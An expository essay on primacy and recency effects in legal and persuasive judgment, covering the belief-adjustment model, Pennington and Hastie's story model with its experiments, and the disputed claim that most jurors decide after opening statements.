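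In the 2017 version, Engel and colleagues describe the 23 points as a correction by participants who realised that they had seen one-sided evidence. They conclude that courts need not worry about jurors forming provisional opinions. But a successful correction would have brought all three groups to roughly the same verdicts. Instead, the participants who saw the incriminating evidence first, initially the most likely to favour guilt, ended up 12 points less likely to convict than those who saw the mixed order. They may have overcorrected or simply given more weight to the recent evidence, and the final verdicts would look the same in either case.

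The participants who never stated a leaning judged the case only once, after all the evidence, yet their verdicts still showed a 27-point recency effect. Asking for repeated opinions therefore can't be the only cause of recency. Qiao and Lagnado found no recency effect among people who judged each side's evidence as a block. The results may differ partly because Engel and colleagues showed the evidence item by item with no chance to reread it, whereas Qiao and Lagnado's block group saw all of one side's evidence together.

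## The belief-adjustment model and when each effect should occur

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model in 1992 to explain why some experiments find primacy and others find recency. They sorted earlier studies by the kind of task participants did, and argued that a single process could produce either effect. In their model, the judge holds a current opinion and moves it up or down as evidence arrives. Whether primacy or recency occurs depends on when the judge has to answer, how complicated the evidence is, how many items there are, and whether they all support the same side.

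### The equation

The model describes each change of opinion as follows:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

- S_k is the judge's opinion after item number k, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the question is whether a defendant is guilty, 0 means certainly innocent and 1 means certainly guilty.
- S_(k−1) is the opinion just before that item, which serves as the anchor. S_0 is the opinion before any evidence.
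- x_k is the item of evidence, and s(x_k) is how strong the judge thinks it is. Two judges can give the same item different strengths.
- R is the reference point with which the judge compares the item.
- w_k is the adjustment weight, between 0 and 1, which determines how far the opinion moves in response.

The value of R depends on how the judge encodes the evidence. In evaluation, the judge treats each item as counting for or against a claim. R is then 0, and s(x_k) runs from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). In estimation, the judge treats each item as suggesting a position on the scale, so s(x_k) runs from 0 to 1 and R is the current opinion, S_(k−1). If someone estimating a restaurant's quality reads a review that suggests 0.6, their opinion rises if it was 0.5 but falls if it was 0.7. Under evaluation, a favourable review would raise it in both cases. Deciding between two opposing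 sides is mostly evaluation, so the predictions below are for evaluation unless otherwise stated.

The weight depends on the current opinion and on the direction of the new item:

- for opposing evidence, w_k = αS_(k−1)
- for supporting evidence, w_k = β(1 − S_(k−1))

Here α and β are the judge's sensitivities to opposing and supporting evidence, each between 0 and 1. Opposing evidence removes a fraction of the judge's current belief, and supporting evidence closes a fraction of the remaining distance to certainty. The same opposing argument therefore moves a more extreme opinion further, which is the contrast effect. *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) also calls it a surprise effect.

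An opposing item lowers a high opinion much less under Bayes' rule than in the belief-adjustment model. Suppose an item lowers the probability of guilt from 0.50 to 0.35. Under Bayes' rule, an item with the same likelihood ratio would lower a probability of 0.90 only to 0.83. In the model with α = 1, the item has a strength of 0.3 and lowers an opinion of 0.90 to 0.63. By the standard of Bayes' rule, someone who follows the model lowers a near-certain opinion far too much, which is why the last speaker has an advantage.

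### Two speeches

Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and hears one speech for guilt and one against it. Each has a strength of 0.3, and both sensitivities are 1.

| Order | After the first speech | After the second speech |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting side first | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.455 |
| Supporting side last | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.545 |

The supporting speech adds 15 points when it comes first and 19.5 when it comes second. Each side does better speaking second, and the recency effect is 9 points.

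To generalize, let *a* be the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that the supporting speech closes, and *b* the fraction of the current belief that the opposing speech removes. With the supporting side first, the final opinion is [S_0 + a(1 − S_0)](1 − b). With the supporting side last, it is S_0(1 − b) + a[1 − S_0(1 − b)]. Subtracting the first from the second leaves *ab*, which is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 in the example.

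S_0 drops out, so the judge's starting opinion doesn't affect the size of the order effect. The size depends heavily on the strength of both cases. Two speeches with strengths of 0.6 would give a 36-point recency effect, while a speech of 0.6 against one of 0.1 would give only 6 points. The same formula holds when each side presents a block of several items, with *a* and *b* as the combined effect of each block. The order effect is smaller if the sides alternate, which matters for the AI debates discussed later.

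Two supporting speeches produce no order effect. The first leaves a fraction 1 − a₁ of the distance to certainty and the second leaves a fraction 1 − a₂ of what remains, so the fraction left after both is (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) in either order. The same reasoning applies to two opposing speeches.

Bergus and colleagues' study of physicians, described in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, allows a rough check of these formulas. When the history and examination came first, they closed a third of the distance between the physicians' average starting estimate and certainty. When the laboratory results came first, they lowered that estimate by 34%. If each item had the same proportional effect in second place, the physicians would have finished at 0.51 with the laboratory results last and 0.63 with the history and examination last. They actually finished at 0.51 and 0.59. The model gets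 the direction right but predicts a gap of 11 points, when the actual gap was 8.

The laboratory results removed nearly the same share of the physicians' belief in either position, 34% when read first and 35% when read last. On the odds scale, they seemed to carry more weight when read last, possibly because of the contrast effect. However, this check uses group averages from one medical case, and individual physicians may have followed quite different rules.

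### Judging once, at the end

For a judge who combines all the evidence before changing their opinion, Hogarth and Einhorn used a second version of the equation:

S_k = S_0 + w_k[s(x_1, …, x_k) − R]

The judge now makes one adjustment, based on the combined strength of the items. Hogarth and Einhorn suggested that this combined strength might be a weighted average of the items that follow the anchor. If the anchor is an opinion the judge already held and all the items count equally, order has no effect. If the first item sets the anchor, the side that presented it can gain an advantage.

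Suppose each side has two items with a strength of 0.3 and the supporting side goes first. Its first item sets the anchor at 0.65. The other three items, one for and two against, average −0.1, so the final opinion is 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.585. With the opposing side first, the anchor is 0.35 and the final opinion is 0.415, so the primacy effect is 17 points. A judge who updated after each item would finish at 0.37 if the supporting side went first and 0.63 if it went last, a recency effect of 26 points.

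Hogarth and Einhorn argued that people in complex tasks update their opinion as they go along, even when asked for it only at the end, because holding many complicated items in mind until then takes too much effort. Complex tasks should therefore produce recency whatever the response mode. Qiao and Lagnado describe a simple task as one in which each piece of evidence is a single item and the participant can be assumed to know the kind of task. A complex task involves a lot of information, unfamiliar material or both.

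Longer series should instead favor primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to become less sensitive to each new item as evidence accumulates, either because they tire or because one more item seems minor beside everything they already know. In the equation, α and β shrink, so the early items carry more weight. Hogarth and Einhorn treated a series of up to about 12 items as short and one of 17 or more as long. The full predictions are as follows.

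| Evidence | Series | Simple task, end-of-sequence | Simple task, step-by-step | Complex task, end-of-sequence | Complex task, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Short | Primacy | Recency | Recency | Recency |
| Mixed | Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |
| Consistent | Short | Primacy | No effect | No effect | No effect |
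| Consistent | Long | Primacy | Primacy | Primacy | Primacy |

Several results described earlier fit the table. Luchins's readers judged Jim once, from a short and simple description, and showed primacy. Dennis and Ahn's students saw a long series of 40 patients and also showed primacy. Anderson's participants judged legal evidence repeatedly and showed recency. But Hogarth and Einhorn knew the older literature when they built the model, so its agreement with studies from before 1992 is weak support for it.

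The table is also of limited help for real trials. Legal evidence is complex and mixed, which favours recency, but a trial with dozens of witnesses is a long series, which favours primacy. The model does not specify how many witnesses it takes for primacy to outweigh recency, or what counts as an item. If jurors treat each side's whole case as one item, a month-long trial is a series of only two items.

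This flexibility makes the model hard to refute. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, a study of risky decisions in a balloon-inflating game, considers the model as an explanation for its results. The players made a decision at every step, but they might also have relied on their overall experience or switched between the two strategies, so they could have been using evaluation, estimation or both. The best tests are experiments in which researchers fix the response mode and the mix of evidence in advance.

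### Auditors and other professionals

Many of those tests come from accounting, where the model became an integral part of research on changing beliefs, according to *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005). Auditors decide whether a company's accounts are accurate by collecting evidence on both sides, one piece at a time. Ashton and Ashton found in 1988 that experienced auditors behaved as an earlier version of the model predicted, though the settings were deliberately simplified.

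Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, used more realistic audit scenarios. They ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors in total. The evidence was all positive in the first experiment and all negative in the second, and order had no significant effect in either, as the model predicts. The third and fourth experiments mixed positive and negative evidence, one using two items and the other four. In the third, order had a significant effect on auditors who answered step by step but not on those who answered at the end. In the fourth, it affected both groups.

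Tubbs and colleagues concluded that the results support the model. The fourth experiment matches the model's prediction for complex tasks. The third found no order effect when auditors responded at the end of the sequence, whereas for a short series of mixed evidence the model predicts recency if the task is complex and primacy if it is simple. Two items may have been few enough for the auditors to consider together. The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. If the 251 auditors were split evenly, each experiment had about 63, and each combination of order and response mode had only about 16 if each auditor saw just one. The null results for consistent evidence may also be due to small samples.

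A later study found recency even when both items of evidence pointed the same way, a case where the evaluation version of the model predicts no order effect. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, confirmed that mixed evidence produces recency and that the effect grows as the two items move further apart in value. When they compared the same people's responses to different pairs of items, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart the items were, whether or not they pointed the same way.

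Estimation could produce this pattern. Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and hears two favourable items, which suggest values of 0.6 and 0.9. With sensitivities of 1, the judge finishes at about 0.71 if the stronger item comes last and 0.63 if the weaker one does. The weaker item lowers the opinion when it comes last because the 0.9 item has already raised the judge to 0.7. If jurors think this way, a prosecutor could weaken a strong case by ending with a mediocre witness, even if everything that witness says is incriminating.

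Tubbs and colleagues (1993) gave people training designed to help them understand the task and assess the evidence, but it did not remove the recency effect. Practice with feedback did not prevent order effects either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified a series of planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification signal, and learned the right answer after each judgment. Three experiments generally confirmed the belief-adjustment model's predictions.

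Professional experience has not reliably prevented order effects either. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1990), in *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment*, found that order affected how reasonable tax professionals thought an ambiguous tax treatment was and whether they would recommend it to a client. The client's preference affected neither. In a later study, *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, the same researchers again found that order affected experienced professionals and client preference did not. Inexperienced professionals showed the reverse pattern.

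Research on military officers suggests that earlier evidence can change s(x_k), the strength of a new item. The model's equation can accommodate any value of s(x_k) but does not predict how it will change. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman describes simulator experiments with Patriot air defence teams. Experienced officers interpreted the same information differently depending on what had come before it. They showed primacy when they could explain away the latest information and recency when they couldn't. In a trial, this would make the content of the first case important. For example, a prosecutor who goes first and shows that the alibi witness owes the defendant money gives jurors a reason to dismiss the alibi before they hear it.

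### Testing the model on legal evidence

The model predicts recency for a short series of mixed legal evidence in both response modes, but results have varied. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998), in *Judicial decision making*, studied the order of evidence together with the availability of background information and found both primacy and recency. Costabile and Klein found recency in end-of-sequence judgments, as the model predicts.

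Qiao and Lagnado compared the two response modes directly. They based their case loosely on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose convictions for murdering her two baby sons were later overturned by the Court of Appeal. The prosecution evidence included damage to a child's brain from lack of oxygen a few hours before death. Participants gave a verdict each time they gave a probability of guilt.

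The step-by-step group's 19-point recency effect also appeared in their verdicts. The reported test statistic corresponds to a gap in conviction rates of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points. The end-of-sequence group showed no significant order effect on either measure, contrary to the model's prediction for complex tasks.

The test statistics imply that the end-of-sequence group's final ratings differed by about 5 points in the direction of recency, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so there may have been a small recency effect despite the null result, or none at all. According to the model, these participants were updating item by item in their heads. If so, their gap should have been close to the 19 points in the other group.

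Qiao and Lagnado suggest that their task may not have been demanding enough to make people switch to step-by-step processing. This would not fully explain the results, because the model predicts primacy when people judge a short, simple series at the end, and the end-of-sequence group showed no sign of primacy either. If each side's block counts as a single item, the model again predicts recency, because this group also gave an opinion halfway through, which would make the task step-by-step. Qiao and Lagnado think the group may instead have fitted all the evidence into one story.

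Their second study tested whether recency depends on how people judge the last block. All 93 participants in the analysis judged the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's as a whole. The final probability of guilt averaged 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The verdicts did not differ significantly either.

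In the first study alone, the final gaps for the two response modes differed by about 14 points, with a margin of error about as large. Combining the end-of-sequence group with the second study's participants gives a gap of about 5 points for people who judged the last block as a whole, with a margin of about 7. The difference from the step-by-step group is still 14 points, but its margin falls to about 12. This is reasonable evidence that judging the last block item by item increases recency, although the comparison relies partly on people from a separate study.

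Qiao and Lagnado did not test the remaining combination, in which people judge the first block as a whole and the last block item by item. Testing it would show whether judging the last block item by item is enough to produce recency, or whether people must judge both blocks that way.

In the second study, participants in both orders also moved further towards the last side than their own ratings of its evidence justified. When the defence came last, their ratings implied a final probability of guilt of 0.70, but they gave 0.55. When the prosecution came last, their ratings implied 0.49 and they gave 0.61, though this second difference was not quite significant. If they had followed their ratings exactly, the result would have been a primacy effect of about 21 points, so the small order effect did not come from accurate use of the evidence. However, people may find it hard to say how likely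 a whole block of evidence would be if the defendant were innocent, which would make these implied probabilities unreliable.

Response mode may not have caused the difference between Qiao and Lagnado's groups, because the people who judged a whole block also saw it all at once. Engel and colleagues' participants saw the items one at a time, and even those who judged only once showed a large recency effect. The model can explain this result as step-by-step processing in a complex task, but the result would fit a simpler rule equally well, that recency depends on whether people can look at one side's evidence all at once. Jurors hear testimony one witness at a time and give one verdict at the end, so they are more like Engel and colleagues' participants than like either of Qiao and Lagnado's groups.

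### Motivation and chunking

Persuasion researchers have proposed a different set of conditions, based on how much the audience wants to think about the issue. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, presented two opposing messages and varied how relevant the topic was to the participants. The first message had more influence when relevance was high, and the second had more when it was low.

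They propose that people who care about a topic think carefully about the first message and form a strong opinion, which they can then use to argue against the second message. People who don't care form only a weak opinion, which the second message easily replaces.

This seems to conflict with Tetlock's experiment, in which people who expected to justify their verdicts presumably thought harder but showed less primacy. In *Motivation to Think and Order Effects in Persuasion*, Petty and colleagues (2001) proposed that the difference depends on chunking, meaning whether the information comes in clearly separate units. If the audience can tell where one side ends and the other begins, motivated people form an opinion at the break, which favours the first side. If the information arrives as a continuous stream, there is no natural point to form one. Motivated people then keep thinking about the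 later items while less motivated people lose interest, so motivation shifts the advantage towards recency. Petty and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. Tetlock's participants read a mixture of evidence about a defendant, so chunking can explain why accountability weakened their primacy effect.

The two accounts often make the same prediction. Asking for an opinion after every item breaks each side's case into small pieces, so a motivated judge should show recency under either account. The predictions differ when a motivated judge hears two complicated cases in separate blocks and decides once. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency for a short series, because the task is complex. The chunking account predicts primacy, because the judge will have formed a strong opinion before the second side begins. If the judge is less motivated, the chunking account predicts a shift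 from primacy to recency, but Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction table does not include motivation.

Qiao and Lagnado's end-of-sequence group saw two separate blocks and showed neither primacy nor recency clearly. Participants earned £1.50 for a nine-minute task and had no personal stake in the case. If some cared enough to show primacy and others showed recency, the two effects could have cancelled out, but this is only a guess because the researchers did not measure motivation.

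A criminal trial comes close to the conditions in which the two accounts make different predictions. Most jurors take the decision seriously, and the prosecution formally finishes its case before the defence begins. If the chunking account is right, that break should help the prosecution. But the defence introduces its arguments during the prosecution's case through cross-examination, so jurors do not hear the two sides as separately as participants in the persuasion experiments did.

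## The case that story structure matters more than speaking position

The theories described so far treat a case as a set of items that each push the judge's opinion up or down. In the 1980s, Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington (not the D. C. Pennington who ran the rape-trial simulation) proposed that jurors use the evidence to work out what happened, and that their verdict depends on which account they come to believe. On this view, whether a lawyer speaks first or last matters less than how easily jurors can turn the evidence into a story.

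### The story model

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) divide a juror's decision into three stages, the first of which is building a story. Witnesses usually describe events out of sequence and leave gaps, so the juror puts the events in order and infers the causes and motives that connect them. In a complete story, something sets the events off, someone forms a goal and acts on it, and the action has consequences. A juror who hears that a man bought petrol the night before his shop burned down will look for a motive, even if no witness mentions one.

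Second, the juror learns what each verdict requires, such as a particular state of mind. In a criminal trial, the judge explains this in instructions at the end. Third, the juror looks for the verdict that best fits the story. If the defendant was "pinned against a wall", for example, the juror may have to decide whether that counts as "unable to escape" for a claim of self-defence. If the story does not establish beyond a reasonable doubt everything that a guilty verdict requires, the juror should acquit.

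The story can also affect how jurors understand the law. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, describe mock jurors who struggled with an instruction that a person claiming self-defence must "exhaust all means to avoid combat". They imagined what the defendant could have done before the fight, and many decided that he should never have been there and wrongly concluded that he had therefore lost the right to claim self-defence.

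A juror may build more than one story. Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, list three things that determine which one the juror accepts and how confident the juror feels:

- Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for.
- Coherence has three parts. The story should not contradict itself or evidence the juror believes (consistency), should fit what the juror knows about the world (plausibility), and should have no important parts missing (completeness).
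- Uniqueness is the absence of another coherent story. A second good explanation lowers the juror's confidence in the first.

Hastie and Pennington use their story model to explain why a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman. The prosecution told one story, organised around a time line, in which Simpson parted from his houseguest at 9:36 p.m., drove about six minutes to his ex-wife's home, killed both victims at about 10:15, and was back at his house by 10:54. The defence offered several alternatives, including professional killers, a racist detective who planted blood, and laboratory staff who contaminated the samples. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, suggests that African American jurors found the claim of planted evidence more plausible than white jurors would have, because they knew of more cases of police misconduct.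 Hastie and Pennington offered this explanation only after the verdict, so it illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

### From stories to verdicts

In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) first asked people from jury pools to explain their decisions about a case. The explanations were stories rather than lists of arguments for and against. People who reached different verdicts told different stories, but did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdicts.

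These people might have produced stories only because an interviewer had asked them to explain themselves. In the first of two experiments Pennington and Hastie published in 1988, participants read 119 statements from the real trial of a man called Johnson, who had killed a man called Caldwell. They gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. According to OnFiction, a blog on the psychology of fiction, people who voted guilty remembered more statements from the prosecution's story and claimed to remember more statements that had never appeared but followed from it. People who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

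This suggests that people build stories without prompting, but they could be choosing a verdict first and then building a story to justify it. To test whether the story causes the verdict, Pennington and Hastie had to make one side's story easier to build than the other's.

### Story order against witness order

In the second experiment, 130 students listened to a tape of 100 statements summarising the same trial. Fifty statements made up the prosecution's story of first-degree murder, and the other 50 made up the defence's story of self-defence. Each side's statements came either in story order or in witness order, the order used in the original trial. The students were then told to choose between murder and not guilty. The table shows the percentage who convicted.

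| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Story order helped whichever side used it. When the prosecution used it, the conviction rate rose by 28 points if the defence also used story order and by 15 if the defence used witness order, an average of about 22. When the defence used it, the rate fell by 19 points if the prosecution also used story order and by 32 if the prosecution used witness order, an average of about 26. With around 32 students in each condition, both averages have a margin of error of about 16 points. When both sides used the same order, the choice of order made little difference.

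The prosecution spoke first in all four conditions, as it would in court, so the experiment measures the effect of structure but does not test which side should open. Any advantage the defence gained from speaking last would have been present in every condition.

The widest gap in the table, between 78% and 31%, is between the two conditions in which one side's evidence was in story order and the other's was in witness order. When all the evidence was in story order, 59% convicted, and when none of it was, 63% did. Changing Minds, a website about persuasion, wrongly presents 78% and 31% as the conviction rates when the evidence was in story order and when it was not.

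The 47-point gap comes from swapping the two sides' structures, so it is the closest match to an order effect, which comes from swapping their positions. Engel and colleagues found that swapping positions changed the conviction rate by about 26 points. Structure looks more important on this comparison, but the experiments used different cases, and the difference between their results could be due to chance. A lawyer also controls the structure of only one side's case. Improving that structure gains 22 or 26 points on average, about the same as Engel and colleagues' order effect.

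Real lawyers may gain less, because they cannot arrange testimony as freely as the researchers arranged statements. A police officer who heard the argument and later made the arrest would normally describe both in one appearance, even if other witnesses saw the events in between. Lawyers have more freedom in their speeches. The prosecutor Marcia Clark, for example, used her time line in her closing argument.

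Pennington and Hastie's other findings give mixed support to their account of confidence. The students' ratings of how strong one side's case was depended on the order of both sides' evidence, as the uniqueness principle suggests. But students were most confident in their verdicts when both sides used story order, which Pennington and Hastie acknowledge they had not predicted. Under the uniqueness principle, two good stories should have made students less confident than one. Perhaps the students felt surer because they could follow the whole trial.

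There is also evidence against the coverage principle. In *Evidence coverage and argument skills* (2004), the participants most certain of their verdicts were not those who had used the most evidence. The story model seems better at explaining which verdict people choose than how sure they are of it.

### Judging once or after each block

Comparing story order with witness order is a weak test, because witness order jumps around in time and scatters related facts. Three experiments that Pennington and Hastie published in 1992 used a stronger test. According to Qiao and Lagnado, they compared story order with issue order, which groups evidence by the question it bears on. For example, all the evidence about motive might be presented together, regardless of when the events took place.

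In the first of these experiments, verdicts again depended on how easily people could build a story, and so did the influence of evidence about a witness's credibility. People remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so better recall of the well-organised case does not explain the results.

The other two experiments varied how people gave their judgments. When people made one judgment at the end, the story model described their decisions better than Bayes' rule or a model that adds up items one at a time. When they judged after each block of evidence, an anchor-and-adjust model, of the same kind as Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, fitted better. A story's completeness had more influence in the conditions where people were more likely to be using stories.

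Asking for a running opinion may therefore change how people decide. Someone who has to give a number after every block has more reason to judge that block on its own and less reason to wait to see how it fits with the rest. Structure should then matter less and the latest evidence more. This would explain why Qiao and Lagnado found a recency effect only with step-by-step judgment. It also means that step-by-step experiments are a poor guide to ordinary trials. However, Engel and colleagues' experiments showed that position can still affect people who judge only once.

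Researchers also disagree about what the story model implies for speaking position. Qiao and Lagnado argue that the order of the two sides should have little effect, because jurors fit all the evidence into one explanation before deciding. Conder, Jaeger and Lane (2023), in *Law and Order*, argue that early evidence should influence jurors more than later evidence, because jurors start with familiar plots, such as a bullied student who finally snaps, and the first facts they hear determine which plot they use. Emily Spottswood, writing in the Tennessee Law Review, similarly argues that jurors' first working theory helps the party who goes first.

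If Conder and colleagues are right, story structure and speaking position are hard to separate, because the first speaker has the first chance to supply the story. Hastie reports an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it introduced the defence's. The reported test statistic fits groups of just 20 people each, which gives the 35-point gap a margin of error of about 29 points.

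An experiment could test whether story structure matters more than speaking position by running each of Pennington and Hastie's four conditions with the prosecution first and again with the defence first. If the story model is right and position is unimportant, conviction rates should depend on how each side structures its evidence and hardly change when the sides swap places.

### Later tests

Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, call the story model the most widely adopted approach to explaining how individual jurors decide. Much of its support comes from evidence that people think in stories, but there is far less evidence that story order changes verdicts.

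In a study of civil cases, Hastie asked 20 students to think aloud after reading about a company that a plaintiff wanted to punish with extra damages. The companies included a boat manufacturer that had not properly recalled a dangerous model and a shopping mall with too few guards. Fifteen students relied mainly on a chronological story, three went through the legal requirements, and two fitted no category. None relied mainly on a list of arguments for and against. The case materials contained no summary story, so the students had to create their own, often supplying corporate greed as the motive.

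These results support the first stage of the model more than the later ones. Only one of the 20 students fully considered every legal requirement in the instructions.

Having a story does not guarantee an advantage. In experiments from Hastie's laboratory, 48–54% of mock jurors convicted after hearing a weak defence story and 42–45% after hearing none. Hastie writes that a weak defence story is worse than no story, but the difference was not statistically reliable, so it is safer to conclude that the weak story did not help.

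Conder and colleagues tested a prediction about the order of events in two online experiments. In the first, 132 people read about six minor offences, such as tripping a stranger who kept cutting in line at a café. Some read that the offenders had difficult backgrounds, such as growing up in poverty or being bullied online, and others that they had ordinary backgrounds. A difficult background led people to choose milder punishments only when they read about it before the offence. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, with 316 people, for both planned and impulsive offences.

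Conder and colleagues used several offences, so the effect is less likely to have come from one unusual example. But reading about the background first put the events in chronological order and also put the mitigating information first, so the result could come from story order or from an ordinary primacy effect. They also asked about punishment for someone who had clearly committed the offence, whereas Pennington and Hastie's students had to decide between two accounts of a killing.

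### Deliberating juries

The students in the 1988 experiment decided alone, and deliberation could weaken or strengthen the effect of structure. It might strengthen the effect because the majority usually wins. Devine and colleagues report that in Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study of 225 real trials, the verdict most jurors favoured on the first ballot became the jury's verdict more than 90% of the time.

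Suppose 12 jurors are drawn at random from a population in which 31% would convict, the rate when only the defence used story order. About 5% of such juries would have a majority for conviction on the first ballot. If the prosecution also used story order, 59% of individuals would convict, and about 64% of juries would have a majority for conviction. A 28-point difference in individual verdicts would become a difference of almost 60 points in first-ballot majorities.

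In *Jury decision making and the Story Model* (2008), Margaret Reardon tested what happens when groups deliberate. Participants watched a videotaped trial, wrote down what they thought had happened and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They then deliberated for about 30 minutes and answered again. Some groups used evidence-driven deliberation, in which jurors discuss the evidence before taking sides, while others used verdict-driven deliberation, in which jurors organise the discussion around the verdicts they favour.

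If story order worked as it did in 1988, putting the prosecution's case in story order should have made pro-prosecution stories more consistent. This happened among students who used verdict-driven deliberation and community members who used evidence-driven deliberation. In the other two groups, pro-prosecution stories were more consistent when the defence's case was in story order.

The story model does not obviously explain why students and community members showed opposite patterns. The groups may really differ, but complicated interactions like this one often turn out to be chance findings. Reardon did find that some measures of story consistency influenced judgments of guilt, which supports the link between stories and verdicts. But her results do not show that story order reliably helps the side that uses it once people deliberate.

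### One case and its limits

The evidence for a large effect of story order relies heavily on one case, a killing outside a bar. This case favoured the theory because the verdict depended on what two men did and intended over a short period, and each side had a full story to tell. In many trials, the defence only tries to raise doubts about the prosecution's story. Hastie and Pennington noted that they had studied mostly criminal cases and had not tested extremely violent or racially and politically charged ones.

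Supporters of this view can reply that people also told stories in the civil cases, where the facts were quite different. This makes it more likely that story building is common. But those studies did not compare story order with another order, so the size of the 1988 effect could still be specific to the Johnson case.

Experienced decision-makers might also respond differently. Hastie and Pennington watched four trial judges decide two of their practice cases. The judges built stories too, but they looked for the facts that would determine the verdict and spent more time on witnesses' credibility. They often reached a decision by comparing the story with an earlier case they remembered. Experienced decision-makers might be better at assembling a story from jumbled evidence, but four judges are too few to show this.

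### Is it just easier to understand?

Another objection is that story order helps by making a case easier to understand, as any clear arrangement might. People generally understand and recall a story better when its events come in the usual sequence. The 1988 experiment cannot rule this out, since witness order was probably harder to follow.

The equal memory scores in the 1992 experiment make it unlikely that people favoured the story-order side simply because they remembered more of its evidence. But someone can remember every fact in a case without seeing how the facts connect, so the scores do not show that people understood both sides equally well.

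The comparison with issue order is more useful. If any clear arrangement were enough, grouping the evidence by issue should work about as well as putting it in story order. An advantage for story order suggests that people benefit specifically from seeing how events led to one another. But the two explanations overlap, because Pennington and Hastie argue that understanding trial evidence largely consists of building a story from it. The distinction may not matter much to a lawyer, but it matters for predicting what will happen in disputes that are not about past events.

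### Disputes without a chronology

Many disputes don't involve a sequence of events. If two debaters disagree about whether a city should ban private cars, or whether freedom matters more than equality, neither can argue their case in the story order that Pennington and Hastie tested.

Chronological order may not be enough to make a case understandable, even when a lawyer can use it. McElhaney, in *Give Chronology a Timeout*, a column for trial lawyers, describes a mock trial of a contract dispute in which the lawyer arranged the testimony and exhibits in strict chronological order, and the result was incomprehensible. Chronological order shows what caused what in a bar fight, where each event tends to lead to the next, but consecutive events in a long commercial dispute may have nothing to do with each other.

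Pennington and Hastie reply that stories are only one kind of causal explanation. They propose that people in other fields build different kinds, such as a doctor's account of how a patient became ill, an engineer's model of a circuit or a diplomat's account of the political forces in a region. A debater who wants to ban cars could likewise start with the ban, then explain how it would change travel, air quality and local trade. Here, the order of causes and effects would be the equivalent of story order.

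This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but Pennington and Hastie's experiments on order used only legal cases. The advice is also less definite, because the events in the Johnson case happened in one order, whereas a policy can have several effects at once and a debater could reasonably begin with any of them.

Disputes about values are even harder, because the two sides may agree on every cause and effect. A speaker can still tell a story, and lawyers sometimes tell one about the jury's own role. In the Simpson trial, prosecutor Christopher Darden asked the jurors to imagine wading through smoke to rescue a baby called Justice from a burning house. A story like this may persuade, but it does not organise the evidence, so the results for story order are no reason to expect it to work.

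## Do most jurors decide after the opening statements?

Most real jurors say they formed their opinions after the opening statements. In an American trial, lawyers usually give these statements before the first witness testifies, to tell the jury what they expect the evidence to show. Many trial lawyers believe that about 80% of jurors make up their minds at this point, but the figure seems to come from a misreading of a famous study. If it were correct, the order of the evidence and the closing arguments could sway only the other 20%, and experiments on the order of evidence would have little bearing on real verdicts.

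### Where the claim comes from

Writers disagree about the percentage of jurors who decide after the opening statements. The jury consultant Donald Vinson claimed in a 1986 trial manual that research put it as high as 80 to 90%, but *Professionalism and Advocacy at Trial* (Frank and Morera, 2012) reports that he cited no research. In 2024, as Donald Trump's hush-money trial began, a teacher of trial advocacy at Harvard Law School wrote in The Conversation that the figure was 65–75% and that 85% of those jurors keep the same position until the end of the trial, crediting "academic psychologists" without naming any. The article also claims that more than two thirds of jurors reach a lasting decision after the openings, but 85% of 65–75% is only 55–64%.

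Lawyers who do cite a source for the claim usually cite *The American Jury*, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 book. Zeisel tried to correct them in a 1987 article, "A Jury Hoax". He wrote that he and Kalven had "never even asked the question" and that the words "opening statement" do not appear in the book. Vinson and Hanley (1989) replied in *Do not ignore this opening statement*. In 1992, William Burke and two colleagues also concluded that lawyers wrongly attributed the claim to Kalven and Zeisel.

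Neither correction ended the confusion. A trial-advocacy text published in 2024 still cites *The American Jury* for the claim that "between 30% and 75%" of jurors decide by the end of the opening statement. Crump quotes this claim in a 2026 law review article, *Beginning the Trial Without Becoming an Outlaw*, and says only that it needs qualifying. The journal's editor added a note calling the attribution a fabrication and quoting Zeisel's denial.

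Some lawyers accept that Kalven and Zeisel collected no data on this question but still advise colleagues that jurors often form a judgment early. De Armas (2020), in *A mind is a terrible thing to change*, explains the lack of data, then tells lawyers that jurors often make a snap judgment after the openings and spend the rest of the trial seeing whether the evidence fits it. She cites no study for this.

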